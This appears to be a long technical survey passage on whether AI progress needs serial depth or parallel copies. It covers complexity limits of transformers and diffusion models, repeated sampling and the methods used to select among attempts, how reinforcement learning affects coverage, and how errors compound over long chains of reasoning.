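Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in NC, and inherently serial if not. The bookshelf problem is parallel by this definition, even though one pass is too shallow to solve it. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They name four kinds of problem as inherently serial: cellular automata such as Rule 110, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions, and mathematical question answering.

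The argument for mechanics uses an imaginary computer that Fredkin and Toffoli described in 1982. Billiard balls bounce off walls and each other, and their collisions carry out a computation. Predicting where the balls end up is therefore as hard to parallelize as predicting Rule 110.

For decisions, Liu and colleagues prove a new theorem about an artificial game. An agent sees a circuit with its inputs and a chain of k gates that all output 1. It commits to one of the two and then collects gates from it. The reward is the depth of the deepest gate it has collected, or zero if any collected gate outputs 0. To choose well, the agent must estimate the depth of the circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1, and even a rough estimate is P-complete to compute. An agent that chose well would reveal this estimate if it were offered chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because its choice would switch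 near that depth. So if NC differs from P, every parallel decision rule does arbitrarily badly in some of these games. They also point out some ways around the theorem. A slow training process might discover a policy that then acts fast, and some applications can tolerate rare disasters.

They sort the main types of model as follows:

| Method | Parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
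|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | Yes | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model (such as Mamba), one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Network that repeats its layers | No | Yes |
| Transformer with chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a TC<sup>0</sup> network | No | No |

A recurrent network updates an internal state after every token, and each update depends on the one before. State-space models also keep a state, but they update it by a linear formula, so a computer can merge many updates into one, as with the swaps. The "yes" for networks that repeat their layers means the serial steps do not have to be written text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer that loops its layers can do any deterministic computation a chain of thought can, in the same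 number of rounds.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models work step by step and yet, according to the table, gain no useful depth from it. They start with random noise and clean it up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if such a model, built on a TC<sup>0</sup> network, can reliably solve a problem with unlimited rounds, the problem was in TC<sup>0</sup> all along. (This is a version of the class that also admits circuits nobody knows how to find efficiently.)

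The proof starts from a known bound on the model's error, which shrinks roughly like d/T, where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of dimensions in which correct outputs can vary. If d stays the same as questions get longer, some fixed number of rounds is enough to be right more than half the time. A fixed number of shallow passes together still form a shallow computation, and a vote over repeated runs removes the remaining errors. In line with this, Liu and colleagues cite findings that image quality stops improving after about 300 rounds, and that one language model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

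The theorem does not apply if d grows with the problem, or if the model is badly trained or trained for another purpose. The first exception is important because a diffusion language model can write out its reasoning, and harder problems then mean longer outputs. *Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck* (2026) shows that T rounds can emulate T steps of an ordinary left-to-right model, but this requires extra space that grows with the square of T. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) finds that context length limits these models. With room for S tokens, neither they nor ordinary language models can solve problems that need more than about S<sup>3</sup> sequential steps.

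There is little evidence on how much of this depth real diffusion models use. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that Google's DiffusionGemma could have up to 28.6 times the depth of the matching ordinary model between readable outputs, if its intermediate drafts do not count as readable. But *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) finds that the gains from longer reasoning in diffusion language models level off.

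### Is mathematics inherently serial?

The argument for mathematical questions is the weakest of the four. Liu and colleagues note that a grade-school word problem amounts to a graph of calculations, some of which need the results of others. Working through the graph resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete. The argument is convincing for word problems of unlimited length, since anyone can rewrite an arithmetic circuit as a word problem. But real school problems take only a few calculations, so a theorem about growing inputs doesn't apply to them.

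Harder mathematics is long enough, but the difficulty is often finding the right approach, as Liu and colleagues say of olympiad problems. Finding an approach is partly a search, which copies can divide among themselves. Liu and colleagues also concede that for problems beyond P, the amount of computation matters more than its depth. Finding proofs is probably such a problem. Checking a solution is even easier to divide. If every step follows from the question and a few earlier steps, a shallow computation can check all the steps at once, as He and colleagues point out. A thousand copies could check a thousand-line proof in the time one copy needs to check a line, provided the proof has no large gaps.

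The experiments cited for the hypothesis do not close this gap. Liu and colleagues rely on *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), which found that longer chains almost always beat majority voting for the same number of tokens in mathematics. In the same experiments, voting still improved some models by more than 10%. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that a Gemini model used about 47 reasoning tokens for every step of an optimal plan, and interprets this as support for the hypothesis. But a steady rate in one model doesn't show that every method has to go through the steps in order.

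He and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of open models with filler, and the models' accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. These models clearly depend on their chains. But nobody knows the best score that a shallow computation could reach on these tests, and the largest model kept the most accuracy on MATH-500 without its chain.

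Some computations that look serial can also be run in parallel in practice. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) describes methods for doing this with recurrent networks, the standard example of a serial architecture. These methods guess the whole sequence of states at once, then repeatedly correct all the guesses together. They save time whenever a few rounds of correction are enough. No theorem guarantees this in every case, but it may be common.

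### Short inputs and computer programs

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve small cases of a hard problem. For example, an eight-layer model tracked 110 updates in one pass, and large language models have many more layers. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) adds that a limit for one fixed depth does not show that deeper models would fail. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as limits on AI in general. It is less help for a fixed model, because running the model faster or in more copies does not add layers. If a problem needs more depth than one pass provides, the rest has to come from tokens the model writes or from outside the model.

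A copy can write a computer program to do the serial steps outside the model. Suppose the copy produces 100 tokens per second and needs five tokens for each order of the books. Working through a million swaps itself would take about 14 hours and fill five million tokens of context. It could instead write a ten-line program in a few seconds, and an ordinary processor would finish the swaps in about a second, still doing them one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal call it "likely intractable in practice" to run a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes.

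This works whenever someone can state the rule for each step exactly. It does not work if each step needs the model's own judgement, as when a lawyer revises an argument after each objection. The speed of the copy still matters for such tasks.

### Representing and learning a computation

The theorems about chain of thought show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal construct theirs by hand, using an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that training often does not find such weights.

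One of their tasks has 60 states like the others, but a shallow circuit can solve it perfectly at any length. Models trained to answer it in one pass reached only 25% at 128 updates. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and were guessing the rest. In another experiment, four-layer models wrote down only some of the intermediate states, such as every second one, and did no better than chance. Four layers can track about 30 updates in one pass, so the network was easily deep enough to handle two at a time. It seems that training failed to find a solution.

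Quality can therefore improve without a matching increase in depth, and the history of language models suggests that it has. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) found that the depth of one pass in openly available models has grown only slowly in recent years. The models have improved greatly in that time, so most of the improvement must have come from longer chains of thought and better steps.

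Long chains do not help much if the steps are unreliable. He et al. gave Qwen3-32B the 60-state problem in words, as an object that turns from one orientation to another. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every orientation, so each step only required looking up one entry. In theory, a chain with one line per rotation solves the problem at any length. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations, 29% after eight, and at most 7.5% after more than eight, and a faster copy would have the same error rates.

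## Experiments with independent copies: sampling, voting and selection

If one chain of thought is unreliable, the simplest remedy is to run the same model on the same problem many times. The copies never read each other's text, so the only coordination needed is choosing a final answer. Success depends on whether at least one copy finds a correct answer and whether that answer can be identified.

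### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Suppose a copy solves a given problem with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent copies all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| p | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
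| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p.

A p of exactly zero is hard to distinguish from a very small one. Even after a model fails 10,000 times in a row, p could be as high as about 0.0003. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. But in practice many decoders discard the least likely tokens, which can make p exactly zero.

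Coverage, also called pass@N, is the share of problems in a set for which at least one of N attempts is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing more than N attempts per problem and calculating how often a random N of them would include a correct one. For example, if one of ten attempts is correct, a random five of the ten will include it half the time.

### Why each further problem costs more

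Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from models that are long out of date. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported issues in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

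Eight Pythia models solved none of those programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code. But one of them, with only 160 million weights, went from 0.27% to 57% on the mathematics test MATH. Many of these successes were probably lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted and many answers in MATH are small whole numbers.

In many of the experiments, coverage rose by roughly the same number of points each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. It rose this steadily because problems differ in difficulty, even though the formula for a single value of p rises quickly to 100% once N reaches a few times 1/p. Take five problems with p equal to 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On average the model solves 0.8 of them with ten attempts, 1.7 with a hundred, 2.7 with a thousand and 3.7 with ten thousand, so each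 further problem takes about ten times as many attempts as the last. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the compute needed for each new problem as often exponential once the easy ones are solved.

Putting a model's average accuracy into the formula is therefore a mistake, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. If a model solves one problem half the time and another once in 10,000 attempts, its average accuracy is 25%. With p = 0.25, the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten attempts. Actual coverage is 50%, because the model will almost certainly solve the first problem but not the second.

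Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale and found that the curves for models of one family had similar slopes but different starting points. To match a better model in its family, a weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts. Using a weaker model can still cost less. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

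Roberts and colleagues apply this reasoning to training. A model half the size needs about half as much computation per attempt, so the same amount of computation allows twice as many attempts. They trained or collected 106 models with up to 901 million weights and concluded that a company planning to sample repeatedly should train a much smaller model on much more text than usual. But they count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that the right attempt can always be identified without extra computation.

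### Picking the right attempt

That assumption fails badly on ordinary mathematics questions. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer problems from MATH, and coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They tried to pick the answer by majority vote, by the score of a second model trained to rate answers, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%. At 10,000 attempts the model had produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but selection picked a wrong answer for more than half of them.

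There are four common ways of selecting:

| Method | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A statement and proof in a formal language | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Tests | A program and examples of correct behaviour | Wrong programs may pass, and right ones may fail |
| Vote | Answers that a computer can compare | The commonest answer may be wrong |
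| Model as judge | Only the attempts themselves | The judge may make the same mistakes as the copies |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so coverage equals accuracy. Proof checkers therefore suit very large numbers of copies.

Tests are a weaker check because they can pass wrong programs, and these errors matter more when correct attempts are rarer. Suppose one program in a thousand is correct, and the tests pass every correct program and one in a hundred wrong ones. Among 100,000 attempts, about 100 correct programs and 999 wrong ones pass. Only about 9% of the programs that pass are correct, and drawing more attempts does not change that percentage.

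Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same program. In another benchmark, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Some of those problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on grade-school problems, and found that more than 90% were sound. The correct attempts were mostly not lucky guesses, so a careful enough judge could have recognised them.

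### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose each copy has a 45% chance of answering 12 to some question, a 30% chance of answering 15, and a 25% chance of giving one of many other answers. Among a thousand copies, about 450 will answer 12 and about 300 will answer 15, so 12 almost always wins the vote. Voting therefore raises the chance of a correct answer from 45% to nearly 100% if 12 is correct, but lowers it from 30% to nearly zero if 15 is correct.

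With enough copies, then, a vote gives the model's commonest answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy over a set of problems approaches the share on which the commonest answer is correct, and no further copies can raise it. (Voting on each small step of a long task is a different case, which the next section covers.)

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses how little the extra copies add. If N errors each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

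$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)$$

Fully independent errors would give σ²/N. The N copies are therefore worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. As N grows, this number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.78, five copies are worth 1.21 independent ones, thirty are worth 1.27, and infinitely many are worth 1.28.

Copies that never communicate still have correlated errors because the same problems are hard for all of them. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, r is 1 and a thousand copies do no better than one. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem, r is 0. The effective number applies to averages and votes but not to coverage, because a single rare success is enough for coverage but hardly affects a vote.

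Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured all this for 13 open models in groups of up to 30 copies. Averaged over the models, coverage grew by between 5 and 20 percentage points:

| Benchmark | One copy correct | At least one of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% |
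| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard (academic knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% |

Voting captured almost none of this. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. The average correlation was 0.78, the value used above. Fortuna and Bertalanič also predicted the result of each vote from how often each answer appeared, with an average error of half a point, so the theory describes these votes well.

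These effect sizes would not carry over to the best current models. None of the 13 models had more than 20 billion weights, and all were instructed to give the answer first and a short justification afterwards. Eleven did so and therefore answered without a chain of thought, but the other two reasoned first. Using a vote among thirty copies instead of a single copy raised those two models' scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points, and changed the other eleven's by between −1.0 and +1.0. Reasoning evidently makes voting more useful, perhaps because chains of thought can fail in many different ways but agree on the answer when they are correct.

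When the copies could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9% for groups of five. But the gain was about the same with one other copy (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). Fortuna and Bertalanič suspect that much of the gain came from the chance to reason before answering again. They had no comparison group of copies that revised alone, though a single copy with five times the tokens gained 12.4 points.

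Averaging numerical estimates works no better. The test here was 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of ten. If b is the error that all copies share on a problem and σ is the random scatter around it, the average of N copies has a squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

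The shared error was typically about 2.0 orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred, and the scatter between copies was 0.75. A single copy would therefore typically be off by about 2.14 orders of magnitude, and the average of infinitely many copies by 2.0. The shared error made up about 87% of a single copy's squared error. Some reference answers were absurd (one gave a person 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> ancestors), but leaving out the most suspicious 27% of problems only lowered that share to 82%.

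### Making the copies differ

Copies of one model share their mistakes, so one could try to make them less alike. The easiest way is to raise the temperature, which makes the decoder choose unlikely tokens more often. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with one model, coverage rose but the accuracy of the vote stayed the same, because the additional answers were spread over many different wrong ones.

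Mixing different models helped more with estimates. Five models of similar size from different developers had an average error of 1.45 together, compared with 1.80 for the best of them alone. On questions with a single right answer, the best team of five different models got 83.2% by voting, above its members' average of 61% but below the 86.8% of its strongest member. An equal vote gives the weaker models too much weight.

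Rance and colleagues used mixing to solve another problem, that of a copy getting stuck when it keeps revising its own answer. A faster copy might spend its extra time on such revision instead of drawing independent attempts. In 27 combinations of revision method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of the runs settled within four rounds on a set of answers that they were unlikely to leave. A faster copy would complete those rounds sooner but would get stuck in the same way.

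Switching at random between three models made this much less common. The mixture found correct answers to a larger share of the problems, by 3.3 percentage points, than the same number of independent attempts by the same three models. But it abandoned correct answers more often, and its final accuracy was lower than that of the strongest model alone until Rance and colleagues phased out the weaker models towards the end.

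### Public examples against a model judge

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested selection with more recent models, all of which reason before answering. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks, which they fixed before running any of the methods. They gave five cheap models up to four times the usual budget and compared them with one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger and more expensive Anthropic model.

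For each of 100 programming problems, each cheap model wrote three programs. That makes 500 sets of three, and 457 of them contained at least one correct program. The number of correct submissions depended heavily on how the choice was made:

| Method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The model judges its three programs | 376 |
| The same, but with the first program if the judge names none | 437 |
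| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

The public examples are the sample inputs and outputs printed with each problem, and separate hidden tests determined which programs were correct. The judge did worse than a single attempt, mainly because it often ran out of tokens or failed to name a program. Submitting the first program in those cases recovered 61 correct answers, but selection using the public examples was still more accurate. In 98 sets with both correct and incorrect programs, it yielded a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 times for the judge with the fallback.

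Mathematics problems have no public examples. On 292 sets of three answers, judging with the fallback gave 186 correct submissions and voting gave 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting was 12% to 21% cheaper.

With all this help, the cheap models caught up with Opus 5.5 in only one of the four domains:

| Tasks | Best result of a cheap model | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
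| Mathematics (60) | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 93 |
| Work in simulated apps (160) | 82 | 148 |
| Work in a computer terminal (30) | 3 | 13 |

Even the programming result did not depend on copies, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 problems with a single attempt each. Opus also solved 99 once Yang and colleagues installed a missing software library. In mathematics, Flash needed extra attempts to reach 52, and at full price these cost $0.176 per problem, compared with $0.103 for Opus's single attempt.

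The results on the app and terminal tasks are harder to interpret. Actions there change the environment (a sent message stays sent), so the models could not try a task several times and keep the best result, and could only draft several plans and carry out one. Two of the models often failed to produce usable plans or choices, one of them in 159 of 160 app tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much choosing between good plans would help. Three or four attempts are also weak evidence about what a thousand could do, though four of the five cheap models solved no terminal task with one attempt, which is not encouraging.

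### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only raise p?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, making successful attempts more likely. This training may only raise p on problems the model could already sometimes solve, in which case enough copies of the untrained model could match the trained one wherever someone can check the answers. If it also adds new abilities, no feasible number of copies would be enough.

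Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the first view. They compared models before and after this training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models won when each had one attempt, and the untrained ones caught up or pulled ahead when each had tens or hundreds. This is how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, did on a set of olympiad-level problems as its training went on:

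| Training steps | Correct with one attempt | Coverage with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME within the attempts allowed. The untrained model solved those 19 and four more.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the chains of thought for the hardest of the rest. The untrained model had a sound chain for five of six such problems, and the trained one for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

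The training method makes the result plausible. In a common version, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. At p = 0.001, a group of eight contains a success 0.8% of the time. The model could still learn to solve hard problems in stages, if practice on easier ones raises p on harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with.

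Later experiments support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a model with 14 billion weights raised its accuracy with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

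On the other side, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights in *Ring-Zero*. Its coverage with 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept rising. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that coverage with 32 attempts also rises if the model has not first studied worked solutions to the same questions. Skipping that stage cannot be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models of Yue and colleagues also skipped it. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to tell, since untrained models often catch up only with more attempts.

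*KARL* (2026) trained a model to work as an agent. The trained model did better with two attempts than the untrained model did with sixteen, but nobody knows how the untrained model would have done with a thousand.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, give the figures that best show what the training is worth in copies. On 120 AIME problems, a small model's coverage changed as follows:

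| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

With few attempts, the training was worth roughly a fourfold increase in copies, and with 256 it was worth nothing. (In *KARL*, one attempt after training matched eight before it.)

Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid of the two models. The hybrid used the untrained model's text, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differed and it used the trained model's choice. With one attempt the hybrid was almost as good as the trained model, and with 256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, more than either model. So training had taught the model some useful choices that did not show up in its own coverage. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training had created new solutions,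 and the hybrid's lead over the untrained model could be due to chance.

Both sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In most of these experiments, training made success much more frequent but changed the set of solvable problems only a little, at least for small models and short training runs. Learning from a better model changed that set more. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had higher coverage than the untrained version at every number of attempts.

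Even a gain that only raises p can be hard to replace with copies when nobody can check the answers. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, four attempts by the untrained model matched one by the trained model if a perfect checker was available. When sixteen untrained copies voted without a checker, they got 16.7% of the problems right, while a single trained copy averaged 19.3%.

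## Experiments on long chains of dependent steps

Repeated sampling and voting suit problems that a copy can answer in one go. In a longer task, each step builds on the one before, so one mistake can ruin everything after it. Running a copy faster shortens the time such a task takes but does not make a mistake at any given step less likely.

### How errors compound

Suppose a copy gets each step right with probability q, its errors on different steps are independent, and it never repairs one. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is

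$$q^H$$

If q is 0.99, this chance falls to half after about 69 steps. If q is 0.999, that takes about 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the length at which the chance of success is s:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln q}$$

For an even chance, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

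| Error rate per step | Steps with an even chance of success | Chance of 1,000 flawless steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | practically 0% |
| 1% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test with short questions, but it lets the model manage tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress in AI look slower than it is.

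Running the whole task many times helps much less. A thousand copies with a 1% error rate per step have an even chance of producing at least one flawless run of 724 steps, and that run is useful only if somebody can identify it. A single copy with a 0.1% error rate has nearly the same chance of completing all 724 steps without an error.

### Dependent errors and repairs

Real models do not fit either assumption exactly. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of different lengths. The ten models that usually wrote out their steps got through an average of 88.8% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28.4% of a 95-step one. A constant error rate of 3.9% per step fits the first figure and predicts about 25% for the second, so compounding alone could explain most of the fall, although averaging over good and bad models could hide some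 increase in the error rate. The kinds of mistake also changed, with skipped steps and wrong or swapped numbers making up 22.5% of first errors in short procedures and 36.3% in long ones.

*ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from their own mistakes. A stronger model judged every step and found errors in 79% of the runs on one benchmark and 96% on another. The agents later repaired 18.7% of the wrong steps and corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any.

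Repairing a fixed share of errors in time has the same effect as lowering the error rate by that share. At an error rate of 1%, a repair rate of 18.7% raises the chain length that has an even chance of success from 69 steps to about 85. A repair rate of 90% would raise it to almost 700. Better models will not necessarily have so high a repair rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding by rereading their own work.

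### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a hundred common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their values to a running total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then brings it to −39.

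With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones of the same family. The models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers when either was the whole task, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the running total.

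The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, even when a turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to a wrong total. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with either all correct ones or a mix containing a chosen share of wrong ones. Even after a fully correct history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. Very large models, with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

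Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Training teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, and a likely continuation of a text full of errors may be another error. If so, an early mistake makes later ones more likely, and the formula q<sup>H</sup> overestimates the chance of success on tasks where a copy sees its own mistakes.

Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to complete the task correctly rather than produce a likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. Non-reasoning models still showed the effect when asked to write out their steps. When asked to check their previous total, Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the reasoning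 Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Deleting all but the last few turns did help. This works for a running total because the next step needs only the latest total, but a lawyer revising a contract may need to know what the other side rejected weeks ago.

The effect probably matters outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures involved something similar. One agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results.

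### Voting with the tokens of a chain of thought

In another test, the models received all the words at once and had to give the total in one turn. Without written reasoning, none of them could handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If errors compound as in the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 9,800 words and Gemini one per 540. (All these models date from 2025.)

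Because addition needs little depth, Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of small matrices, which theorists believe need more depth as the number of matrices grows. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they did much better with it.

Sinha and colleagues also compared one chain of thought with a vote among many copies that used the same total number of tokens. They tested Gemma 3 12B with two words per turn. The copies answered each turn without reasoning, and the researchers took the most common answer. The vote did only slightly better than a single answer without reasoning, and much worse than the chain of thought.

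Models that don't write out their reasoning nearly always fail when each turn involves two words, and voting on their answers cannot fix this. The experiment covers only one model, and Sinha and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Longer reasoning or more samples

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel and sequential attempts more broadly, testing five open models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. The parallel attempts were independent, while each sequential attempt could read the earlier ones and improve on them. In both versions, a vote among the attempts determined the final answer. The sequential version scored higher in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, test and number of attempts, with one tie and one narrow loss.

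The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B solved 23 of 30 problems when it made six attempts in sequence and 9 when it made them in parallel. On the science questions, sequential attempts led by more than five points in only 4 of 15 combinations.

The 4,096-token limit probably explains much of the gap in mathematics. A hard competition problem can take more reasoning than that, so an independent attempt may reach the limit before finishing, while a sequence of attempts can continue from where the last one stopped. Adding more parallel attempts of the same length does little to fix this. Nine parallel attempts by Qwen3-235B solved 11 problems, only two more than six attempts did.

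The exact scores are also doubtful. For GPT-OSS-120B with six attempts on the 2024 AIME, one of the paper's tables lists 66.7% for the sequential version, but another lists at most 56.7%, which is no better than the parallel version.

Refinement also worked well for images. *UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to draw an image, then criticise and edit it over several rounds, and compared this with drawing independent images and having a scoring model choose the best one. On a test of following complicated instructions, four rounds of refinement did as well as ten independent images. On a set of visual puzzles, ten rounds gave 11.5% correct answers, compared with 8.6% for ten independent images. Before the model was specially trained to do this, its images got worse from round to round, and it could not judge them properly.

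Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, found that a mixture worked best. They had models write programs together with formal proofs of their correctness. After each turn, the model saw the error messages from Lean, the proof checker. A given number of calls to the model could go into a few long attempts or many short ones. The best length was between 6 and 16 turns, after which it was better to start afresh. (Longer attempts came out ahead only at the largest budgets, because the comparison allowed no more than 32 attempts.)

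The best mixture also depended on how the system used its calls. With GPT-5 on one benchmark, starting a second independent attempt became better than continuing the first after 22 calls. With a different system, which split each proof into subgoals and kept the finished parts, continuing the first attempt remained better for 1,200 calls. This system did not help every model. Compared with the simple attempts, which had a smaller maximum budget, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the Verina benchmark from 55.6% to 57.7% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 74.1% to 66.7%.

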